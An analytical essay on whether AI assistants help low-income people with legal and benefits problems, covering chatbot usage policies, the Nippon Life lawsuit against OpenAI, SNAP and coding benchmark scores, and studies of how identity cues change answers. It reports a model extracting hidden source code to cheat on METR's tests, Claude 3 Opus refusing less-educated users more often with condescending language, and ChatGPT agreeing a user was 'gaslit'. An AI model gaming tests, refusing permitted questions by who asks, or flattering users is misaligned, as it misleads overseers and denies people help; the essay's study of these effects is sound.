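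Twelve answers are too few to rank the chatbots, and Georgia Appleseed has its own AI tool. But the results fit the threshold calculation fairly well. If all seven unflagged answers were right and the stakes matched the invented example, the chatbots' 58% success rate would make them better than no answer but worse than a free adviser. Georgia Appleseed provides legal services to about 300 families a year, while Georgia schools suspend or expel more than 130,000 students. A referral alone would therefore leave most parents without help, but a chatbot can add one to a useful answer in a single sentence.

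### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid people to build or offer AI tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also forbid suggesting that the AI itself holds professional credentials. The previous version, from October 2025, banned the "provision" of such advice, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out at the time that people could still ask ChatGPT legal and financial questions. The rule changed what users had agreed to, and therefore who might be liable.

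The current rule is therefore stricter for a charity than for ChatGPT's own users. A charity that used OpenAI's models to build an assistant for people with debts would have to involve a lawyer if the advice required a licence, but the warehouse worker can ask ChatGPT directly. Most legal aid organisations employ lawyers, so the burden on them may be small, but it could be heavier for a food bank or a library.

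OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes actions without human review, and its list of sensitive areas includes housing, credit, legal matters and essential government services. An AI agent that filed the worker's Answer before anyone had read it would break this rule. The policy doesn't require the reviewer to have any qualifications, though, so a quick look by the worker herself might be enough.

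A separate document, the Model Spec, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included a rule to "Provide information without giving regulated advice", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This is close to the line the workshop experts drew, and it too leaves unclear when telling someone to meet a court deadline becomes advice.

Other companies also rely on warnings. In response to the Which? test, Google said that its products recommend consulting a professional on sensitive topics such as legal and financial matters, and Microsoft said that Copilot isn't designed to replace professional advice. Bloomberg Government describes disclaimers as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to protect themselves from legal claims. That reason applies whether or not the user can afford a professional, so disclaimers are a poor guide to how much caution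 a particular user needs.

### Can a chatbot practise law?

US states restrict who may practise law on someone else's behalf. A federal case in Chicago, still pending in October 2026, is among the first to test whether a chatbot's developer can break such a law. Kalish (2026) describes the allegations in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. A woman settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer explained that the settlement prevented this. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed.

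She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. According to the insurer's complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements with ChatGPT's help. After the court refused to reopen the case, she brought a new lawsuit. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that the filings included an invented citation. It is suing OpenAI for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*.

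OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). In the filings that Kalish quotes, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that "advances access to justice" and argues that a system which predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and showed intent through the way it trained the model. It also cites OpenAI's description of AI agents that had gone to "extreme lengths" to achieve a goal.

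Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a mere word predictor, but both claims can be true. A self-help book about debt lawsuits can improve access to justice without intending anything. The better argument against OpenAI is that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a person's letters and draft a motion in reply, which is much closer to what a lawyer does.

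The court may not settle the wider question. Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit, but Nippon Life sued under an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The case shows a cost that the threshold calculation leaves out, because the user's opponent is the one suing over the bad advice. If Nippon Life wins, a debt buyer might try a similar claim over an assistant that helped a defendant reply.

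New York's legislature has considered a bill that would let people sue over harm from chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, argues that chatbots should meet the same standard as people, who commit a crime by pretending to have a licence. A right to damages would also give users a remedy they now largely lack. The experts in the 2023 workshops raised the same concern, because clients can hold lawyers to account for bad advice, while chatbot companies rely on disclaimers.

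Opponents object that the bill covers far more than impersonation. The law firm Dechert described it in April 2026 as barring chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop unlicensed people from giving. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, fears the bill would hinder chatbots from giving basic information and lead to frivolous lawsuits.

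The industry has an obvious interest in avoiding lawsuits, and a court might read the bill narrowly, since anyone may already tell a friend the deadline for answering a debt claim. But a company that wasn't sure could avoid the risk by having its chatbot refuse, and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose most. The amended bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and has not passed. A narrower law could ban chatbots from claiming to be lawyers but still let them tell a defendant how to reply to the court.

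## Is the help worse than with software?

Assistants make serious mistakes about benefits, evictions and lawsuits, but they also make mistakes in code. SNAP offers the best chance of comparing the two kinds of help, because Vals AI has scored 50 models on it and some also have recent coding test scores.

### Scores on software and on SNAP

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a way to measure models' software ability by how long tasks take human experts. METR estimates the expert time for each task, has a model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. A model with a one-hour time horizon should finish about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, and a larger share of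 shorter ones.

Time horizons have grown fast. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) puts the time horizon at about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November 2026 update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

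Most coding tests give percentages instead. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets long jobs for a model to do through a computer's command line. MindStudio reports scores of about 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SWE-Bench Pro uses tasks from real software projects, and Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. (Leodex's headline names GPT-5.5, but its summary names the Pro version.)

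Four of these models also have a SNAP score in the October ranking.

| Assistant | Coding test | Coding score | SNAP pass rate | SNAP minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3% | 70.4% | −9.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 58.6% | 60.9% | +2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 74.9% | +19.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 66.5% | +29.2 |

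The last column is meaningless, and I include it only to show why. — 

Claude Fable 5 appears ten points worse at SNAP than at coding, and its successor appears nineteen points better at SNAP than at coding, mainly because their rows use different coding tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, so the score compared with its SNAP score can be far below it or level with it, depending on the test chosen.

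The order of the models is more informative. On each coding test, the model that scores higher also has the higher SNAP score. This suggests that some of the same ability helps with both, but two pairs of models are very little evidence.

### Rubric points and finished tasks

Coding tests usually count only finished tasks, so a repair that passes nine of ten checks scores nothing. Vals AI gives credit for incomplete answers about SNAP because it counts rubric points.

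A rough conversion shows how much this matters. The average SNAP scenario has about 6.4 rubric points, and Claude Opus 5 meets 76.9% of them. If it met each point independently of the others, the share of its answers that met every point would be

0.769^6.4 ≈ 0.19

The top-ranked model might complete only about a fifth of its scenarios under a coding test's rules. The true share is probably higher, because a model that understands a scenario tends to meet several of its points together. It could reach about 77% if every answer met either all of its points or none.

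The makers of these tests also choose questions differently. Vals AI weighted its scenarios towards problems that SNAP clients often have. Makers of coding tests want to tell the best models apart, so they add harder tasks once models master the old ones, as METR did this year. A coding score can therefore be low because models have become good at ordinary coding and the test now includes harder tasks.

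Grading errors distort both sets of results. The SNAP judge failed 18% of the points that experts passed, so it may be too harsh. Automatic checks on code can be too lenient. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a software project, rejected half of the changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. Models can also pass by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

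Time horizon estimates also depend on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would use tasks that are equally hard for trained people, such as SNAP questions that take a caseworker 20 minutes and bug fixes that take a programmer 20 minutes. Experts in each field would accept or reject each of the assistant's answers as a whole. Caseworkers and programmers would also do the same tasks, and the same experts would grade their work.

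The human scores could reverse the result. Suppose experts accept 60% of an assistant's SNAP answers and 75% of its software repairs, but accept 65% of the caseworkers' answers and 95% of the programmers' repairs. The assistant scores lower on SNAP than on repairs, but it comes much closer to matching a trained person there. Vals AI has no human baseline. METR has one, but it is weaker than it looks because, as Faisal points out, most of the human times for its new tasks are estimates.

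Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for benefits questions. A caseworker can look up how the office reschedules a missed interview in under a minute, but an assistant without the office manual may never find out. A coding assistant normally has access to the project's files. Unless the SNAP assistant also gets the manual, the comparison partly measures access to documents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents in their real work, rather than how agents do on coding tests. The agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results vary widely even within this technical work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training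 runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

These figures are far below the week-long tasks in METR's update. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the two kinds of evidence at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The real tasks that models complete at that rate take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Naam had to infer those estimates from a general index of model ability and some of the tasks that employees delegated may have been impossible. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

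Developers, then, also get much less reliable help with their own messy problems than coding tests suggest, so comparing a SNAP conversation with a tidy coding test probably exaggerates the SNAP client's disadvantage. The available scores aren't enough to establish how large that disadvantage is, although the programmer, unlike the client, can still run the code.

### Newer models that score lower

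If training made assistants better at everything at once, SNAP scores should rise with each release, and they usually do. The October ranking includes 17 pairs of successive model versions (counting GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5.5). The newer version scored higher in 12 pairs and lower in five.

| Assistant | SNAP pass rate | Cost per question | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.1% | $1.89 | 13 min |
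| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9% | $3.95 | 30 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.6% | $5.95 | 80 min |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | $3.97 | 40 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | $8.85 | 61 min |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56.6% | $2.49 | 31 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.3% | $0.69 | 50 min |

Chance could account for some of the falls. Vals AI doesn't publish how much scores vary between scenarios, but a standard deviation of 30 percentage points is a reasonable guess. With 230 scenarios, the standard error would be about 2 points for one model's score (30/√230) and about 2.8 points for the difference between two models. GPT-6 Sol is 4.3 points below GPT-5.5, a difference of 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Its fall of 9.9 points from GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.5 standard errors, which is almost certainly too large to be due to chance.

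The fall from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to judge. It is 6.3 points, a little over two standard errors, which would be fairly convincing if someone had set out to compare only those two models. Among 17 comparisons, one fall of that size is less surprising. However, all the models answer the same scenarios, so the true standard error is probably smaller than this estimate. Running both models several more times would help show whether the fall is real.

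Less work per question may explain GPT-6 Sol's result. OpenAI charges half as much per token for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cost per question fell by 72%, so GPT-6 Sol probably processed only a little over half as much text. It also took half as long. The lower price may mean that it is a smaller model, as two models called "Sol" aren't necessarily the same size. A setting that limits how long the model reasons could also reduce the work per question.

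That explanation doesn't fit Claude Opus 5.5. Its price per token is 20% lower than Claude Opus 5's, but each question cost 50% more, so it probably processed nearly twice as much text and still scored lower. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than GPT-6 Sol at just over a quarter of the cost. Searching more doesn't reliably help either. In the June study, Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1%.

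The models' behaviour may have changed instead. A programmer often wants an agent to work without interrupting, whereas a SNAP client needs one that stops to ask about a missing fact. These styles differ widely in Anthropic's usage data. When people have Claude write a blog post or article, the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has one human prompt, while the median conversation in its chat and office products has 13 rounds. Training a model for the first style could plausibly make it worse at the second. A simple check would be to count how often Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 question the simulated client.

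A new version can therefore be worse for SNAP clients, but the falls don't show a trade-off with coding. Showing one would require coding scores for the same versions under the same settings. GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 20 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, isn't in the SNAP ranking.

### Why progress might not carry over

The most common explanation is that a computer can check code automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics for this reason, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. In one of METR's newer tests of work that requires judgment, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Epoch AI also cautions that the recent acceleration in coding and mathematics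 may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

But much benefits advice can be checked, including filing deadlines and payment amounts. Although GPT-6 Sol did poorly with SNAP clients, it calculated 95% of PolicyEngine's tax and benefit amounts correctly. Programmers write tests as part of their ordinary work, so AI companies had a huge supply ready to use, whereas someone has to pay for an equivalent for benefits letters. Training can improve judgment too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

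A second cause is missing or changing information, such as Missouri's password-protected memos. But the median pass rate was only two points lower in states where counties or districts run SNAP (57.9%, against 59.9%). If unpublished local procedures were the main problem, the gap would probably be larger. The model's skill also matters, since GPT-4o-mini made mistakes in the older tenancy test even when it had the right statute. Vals AI proposes testing how well models do with trusted official documents, which would separate the effects of missing information and lack of skill for SNAP.

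Companies may also train and test AI most on the work they do themselves or can sell. The broadest evidence comes from *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. It finds that AI agent development centres on programming, far out of proportion to programming's share of employment and economic value.

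Matching benchmarks to occupations would only partly solve the problem, however. Benchmarks that mirrored the labour market perfectly would cover the work of caseworkers and housing lawyers, but they could still leave out people who claim food assistance or answer an eviction notice for themselves, because doing so isn't an occupation.

### What people use assistants for

Company data show the same concentration on programming. The Decoder reports that coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users for the June edition of its Economic Index and found that roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, similar to those fields' share of Claude usage. Only 4% of US workers have such jobs.

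The quality of an assistant's help affects how much people use it, and usage may also affect quality. People may bring code to Claude because it is good at code, and Anthropic may then improve its coding further because so many customers pay for it. So low use of assistants for benefits questions wouldn't show that people don't need the help.

People also use Claude for advice fairly often. Guidance was the main output of 11% of conversations in Claude's chat and office products, compared with about a sixth for code and technical work. More than 80% of the guidance was for personal use. Tax requests in the US were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic therefore has plenty of evidence that people bring official paperwork to Claude, even if its largest group of users writes software.

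The same data point to a difference in which models people use, rather than in what a model can do. Opus, Anthropic's more powerful line of models, handles 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in the chat and office products. On SNAP, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 11 points below Claude Opus 5. Someone asking about food assistance in a chat window is therefore less likely to get the stronger model than someone fixing code, though this may partly be the users' own choice. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among the company's business customers, where users in technical fields use its frontier models more often.

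### Do richer people's local problems go better?

SNAP questions concern poor people and depend on local rules, so either could explain why assistants answer them badly. Homeowners also depend on local rules when they appeal against a property tax bill or seek planning permission for an extension. If assistants do just as badly on those problems, the cause is the rules rather than the poverty of the people affected.

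A direct test would compare four kinds of question:

| | Mostly affects poorer people | Mostly affects richer people |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule nationwide | Hours of work that SNAP requires | Federal tax on the sale of a home |
| Rule varies locally | Rescheduling a missed SNAP interview | Appealing against a county property tax bill |

Suppose an assistant scores 80% on national questions and 60% on local ones, for both richer and poorer people's problems. Local rules would then explain the whole difference. If it still scored 80% and 60% on richer people's questions but 70% and 50% on poorer people's, local rules would lower the score by 20 points for both groups, and something else, perhaps a lack of training on poor people's problems, would lower it by another ten for the poorer group. The questions would also have to match in other ways, including whether the authority publishes the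 rule and how recently it changed.

Vals AI tested only SNAP, so its scores can't separate these explanations, but other cases give some indication. GOV.UK Chat's mistake about the tax on giving away a house would mostly hurt people with property, but that rule is national. New York's MyCity chatbot gave landlords wrong information about local law. Landlords are generally better off than their tenants, but the law protected poor tenants, so this case doesn't isolate the cause either.

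Software provides a more useful comparison. The maintainers who rejected half of the working code changes objected to code quality and breaches of their projects' conventions. Conventions are a kind of local rule that differs between projects, and the people who have worked on a project longest know them best. Assistants break them even though they have been trained and tested more on programming than on almost any other subject, and even though the people affected are often well paid.

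Local rules are therefore a likely cause of at least part of the trouble with SNAP, though neglect of poor people's problems may also be a cause. How much harm a mistake does still depends on how much money the person has. A homeowner can pay an architect to check an assistant's advice before building an extension, but a SNAP client may have to wait more than an hour on the phone to check an answer.

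## The same question from a different person

Two people in Indiana lose their jobs, apply for SNAP and miss the phone interview. Each asks an assistant how to reschedule it. One mentions having worked as an accountant, the other as a cleaner. Their savings, households and incomes are the same, so the right answer is the same for both. If the cleaner gets a worse answer, the assistant's help differs by user, and an average score on SNAP questions can't show that difference.

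Researchers test whether a model helps some people less than others by comparing its answers to copies of a question that differ only in an identity cue, such as whether the person asking is a cleaner or an accountant. They often send each copy several times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. They also include a copy with no cue so that, if the answers differ, they can tell whether the cleaner got less help than usual or the accountant got more.

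*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) divides identity cues into names and other surface markers, writing style (including dialect), and stated identity, such as "I left school at fourteen". Names are easy to swap, but one name can suggest a gender, an ethnic group and a social class at once. A stated identity doesn't have to be inferred. Few people mention their schooling before asking about a bill, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may have stored it. Every message has a writing style, but changing the style means changing the words of the question, which may accidentally change its meaning.

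### Biographies before exam questions

The best-known result comes from telling models who the user is. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The questions included 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

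On TruthfulQA, all three models answered fewer questions correctly for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English than when they were given no user biography. The drops on SciQ were smaller, and GPT-4's were not statistically significant. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers generally fared worst. Among highly educated users, country of origin made no significant difference to GPT-4's or Llama 3's performance, but Claude did worse for Iranians.

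The refusals attracted the most attention, and only Claude's rose.

| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals to less educated foreign users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |

In one refusal, Claude said that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude could answer such questions for other users, so it abstained because of who was asking, which is the wrong reason. In the debt example, an assistant should have been most ready to answer the person with no adviser, and a villager with little schooling probably has fewer people to ask than a graduate does.

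Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. Some of the examples are clearly aimed at the user, but others are in broken English, as if Claude were playing the person in the biography. If Claude was sometimes role-playing, some of its wrong answers may have been part of the role too, and a real user with the same background might never see them.

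The researchers also warn that the results may be exaggerated, because a language model wrote most of the biographies and language models tend to caricature the people they portray. They acknowledge that people seldom introduce themselves this way, although a chatbot's memory feature could supply similar details.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally published the paper in March 2026. A month earlier, MIT News had presented it as evidence that "leading AI models perform worse" for these users. But the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on current ones.

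Newer medical tests suggest that outright refusals have become rare. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, but the test varied only the language, not the user. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying the user by wording the same health questions as people with more or less medical knowledge might. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models answered all of them. But these questions were low-risk and included no user biographies, so the results don't show how a current Claude model would treat the villager.

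Refusal can also be the right response. *SocioEval* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models to choose between two people, for instance to fill a job, with almost no information besides their social class. The share of biased replies ranged from 0.42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral's small model, and Claude models sensibly refused more than 80% of the time. But the test measures how a model judges people described to it, so a model that does well could still give worse advice to a poor user.

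### Sensitivity and bias

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's writing instead of invented biographies. The 8,011 conversations, between 1,396 people and various chatbots, came from PRISM, a dataset that also records each person's age, gender, ethnicity, education and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before a fixed question about benefits, law, medicine, politics or pay, as if the user had changed the subject. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or give a single figure for pay.

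The researchers measured sensitivity and bias. A model's answer to a question is sensitive to a trait if it differs significantly between groups. The model is biased if its answers differ in the same direction across a whole set of questions. Suppose a model is ten percentage points more likely to tell women than men that they qualify for housing aid, and ten points less likely to tell women that they qualify for help with child care. Both answers are sensitive to gender, but there is no bias across the pair, even though a mother who asks only about child care is less likely than a father to be told she qualifies.

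In some subject areas, each model was sensitive to gender or ethnicity on more than half of the questions. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the study's significance threshold. On benefits, Qwen3 was much more sensitive than Llama 3, but both told women and non-binary people that they were eligible less often than they told men. Each question gave all the facts that eligibility depended on, and gender was not one of them.

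The legal results were less consistent. Qwen3 gave more favourable answers to Black users than to white users, and less favourable answers to people of mixed ethnicity. Llama 3 showed no ethnic bias, but favoured women and non-binary people over men. Across all the groups, those favoured by one model tended to get less favourable answers from the other (a correlation of −0.52). Whether a tenant's group helps or harms them might therefore depend on which assistant they use.

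With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so sensitivity on half the questions doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. On the chart of benefits results, the biases are on the order of 0.05 in log odds, which would reduce a 50% chance of "yes" to about 48.8%. This would rarely change what one claimant reads, although it could affect many people if a benefits agency relied on the model.

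Kearney and colleagues started with a larger set of questions and kept those that each model was least certain about, which also made the legal and medical answers more likely to change with the person asking. They scored consistency, not accuracy, so a model that told fewer women they were eligible could have been wrong about women more often or less often.

Yes/no answers leave out most of what makes advice good or bad. An assistant might tell both the accountant and the cleaner "yes, you can reschedule" and then give only the accountant the phone number. But a full explanation might also let a user notice that the assistant had applied the wrong income limit. The earlier conversations differ in both topic and style, and some people may have stated their identity outright, so the experiment can't show which of these changed the answers. The researchers also tested education, but they single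 out age, religion and region as the traits that mattered most besides gender and ethnicity, and income is not on their list.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Other researchers did not reproduce the benefits result when they changed the cue and the models. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reused 100 of the benefits questions in a larger set of tasks, with seven older models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. These models were more likely to tell non-binary users that they could get benefits, the opposite of what Kearney and colleagues found.

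Weeber and colleagues compared six cues about the user. Four were a name or a stated trait, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The other two were a real earlier conversation and one written by a language model. They tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and trait. They found significant differences in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the trait, in nine with real conversations, and in only one with names in the system prompt. A study of the same models could therefore have found nearly equal treatment or unequal treatment almost everywhere, depending on which of these cues it used.

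Weeber and colleagues suggest that when a user mentions a personal trait, a model treats it as a hint that the user wants it taken into account. That is reasonable in ordinary conversation, because someone who writes "I am 62" before asking about benefits usually thinks their age matters, and often it does.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and the law. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models. To include dialect, they translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, so "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker reviewed the translations.

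In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two cues for race led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or white users got the more favourable answer. A study with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about a third of the time. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often, in six of the nine combinations. Answers to Black and white users under the same kind of cue were also much more alike (a correlation of 0.98 on average) than answers to the same group under different kinds of cue (0.66).

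A model can treat members of a group differently without recognising the group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time if the prompt stated their race, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect. The reading level of the prompt, however, predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The models may therefore have been reacting to the sentences rather than to an impression of the writer, though the outcome for speakers of the dialect is the same either way.

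GPT-5.2, a newer model, gave yes/no answers on health and the law that did not differ significantly by the user's inferred race, but the salaries it suggested differed by about $1,200. The study didn't cover benefits or vary the user's income or schooling.

A test with Chilean names comes closer to measuring the effect of social class. Abeliuk and colleagues asked three models in Spanish for advice in nine areas of life. Each request opened with "My name is", and only the first name and surname changed, to suggest high or low social status. Across all nine areas, the differences were small and mostly not significant.

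Employment was the main exception. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status names, and a judge model rated its answers to them as more helpful by 0.26 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to someone with a high-status name would be rated more helpful than one to someone with a low-status name about 57% of the time. But Qwen 2.5 was more positive towards people with low-status names, and the newer Qwen 3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers compared many measures across areas and models without correcting for all of them together, so some of the employment result could be due to chance.

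These studies don't show either that assistants generally favour the rich or that they treat everyone alike. Writing "I am a cleaner" may change a model's answer a lot, while giving a cleaner's name may hardly change it.

### What the user writes

Real users differ in both who they are and what they ask. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues found a way to separate the two in *AI Financial Advice* (2026). They had 1,000 US adults write prompts asking for advice on saving and investing, and used GPT-5.2 to answer them. The model advised men to hold more of their money in diversified share funds than it advised women to hold.

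The researchers then took the prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label at random, such as "I am a man". Comparing the advice for the same prompt under different labels let them separate the model's response to gender from the effect of what men and women wrote. About one third of the gap came from the label and two thirds from the prompts. Labels for race left the advice essentially unchanged. The paper's main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

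GPT-5.2 recommended lower shareholdings in response to prompts from people with low financial literacy, and lower saving in response to prompts from people who had never asked AI about money. In the researchers' simulation, each group would have about 5% less wealth at age 60 than its counterpart if it followed the advice. GPT-5.2 received only the prompts, so the cause must be something in them. It could be relevant information, such as a fear of losing money, which would make this mostly a difference in use. Or it could be clumsy wording that has no bearing on the right investment, which would make it a difference by user. Choukhmane and colleagues ran their label experiment only for gender and race, so the question remains open for people who know little about finance.

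Wording matters even when the request stays roughly the same. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real Chinese requests for help with writing and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They sent 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their replies, but they produced weaker writing when a request had weaker vocabulary, organisation or development of ideas.

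One step up a four-level fluency scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the aspect of fluency. Going from the lowest level to the highest on the most influential aspect would add about 0.4 points. The judge model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. It is still worrying that less fluent messages got worse replies, because a migrant who asks for help with a letter to a landlord often does so to make up for weak written English.

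### Adapting to a reader, or giving less

A different answer isn't necessarily a worse one. Take the warehouse worker sued over a credit card debt, and suppose she lives in California. An assistant might tell a paralegal in the same position that a responsive pleading is due in 30 days and that the court may waive the filing fee. It could put the same facts to the worker like this:

"You have 30 days to reply. Fill in the form called an Answer, have a copy delivered to the other side's lawyer and file the original with the court. Filing costs $225 to $450, but you can ask the court to waive the fee if you can't afford it."

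This version is longer and easier to read, and the worker can do everything that the paralegal can. Now suppose the assistant guesses from her spelling that court would be too much for her:

"You have 30 days to reply, and filing costs at least $225. It may be easier to call the company and agree on a payment plan."

The second version is as plain as the first and contains no obviously false statement. But it doesn't tell her about the fee waiver, and she may start paying a debt that the company couldn't have proved in court. Both versions could pass a test of accuracy or reading level. To detect the difference, someone has to list the options, deadlines and warnings she needs and check whether each version includes them.

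An assistant can therefore safely change its vocabulary, examples and order to suit the reader, but it should drop an option only when a fact rules it out, and bad spelling doesn't. If the worker mentions that she has no income, the fee waiver belongs near the top of the answer. If she mentions that she has already filed her Answer, the filing instructions can go. An explanation she didn't need takes her a few seconds to read, but an option left out because the assistant misjudged what she can cope with could cost her $3,000, and she has no way to notice that it is missing.

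Long lists of options often put people off, as Hagan found with warnings, and a shorter answer could get more people to act. That is a reason to cut unlikely options for everyone whose case has the same facts, including the paralegal. Giving everybody identical text isn't fair either. The 2,000-word reply about unused SNAP benefits in Missouri would have been the same for a lawyer and for someone who struggles to read, but only the lawyer would have got much out of it.

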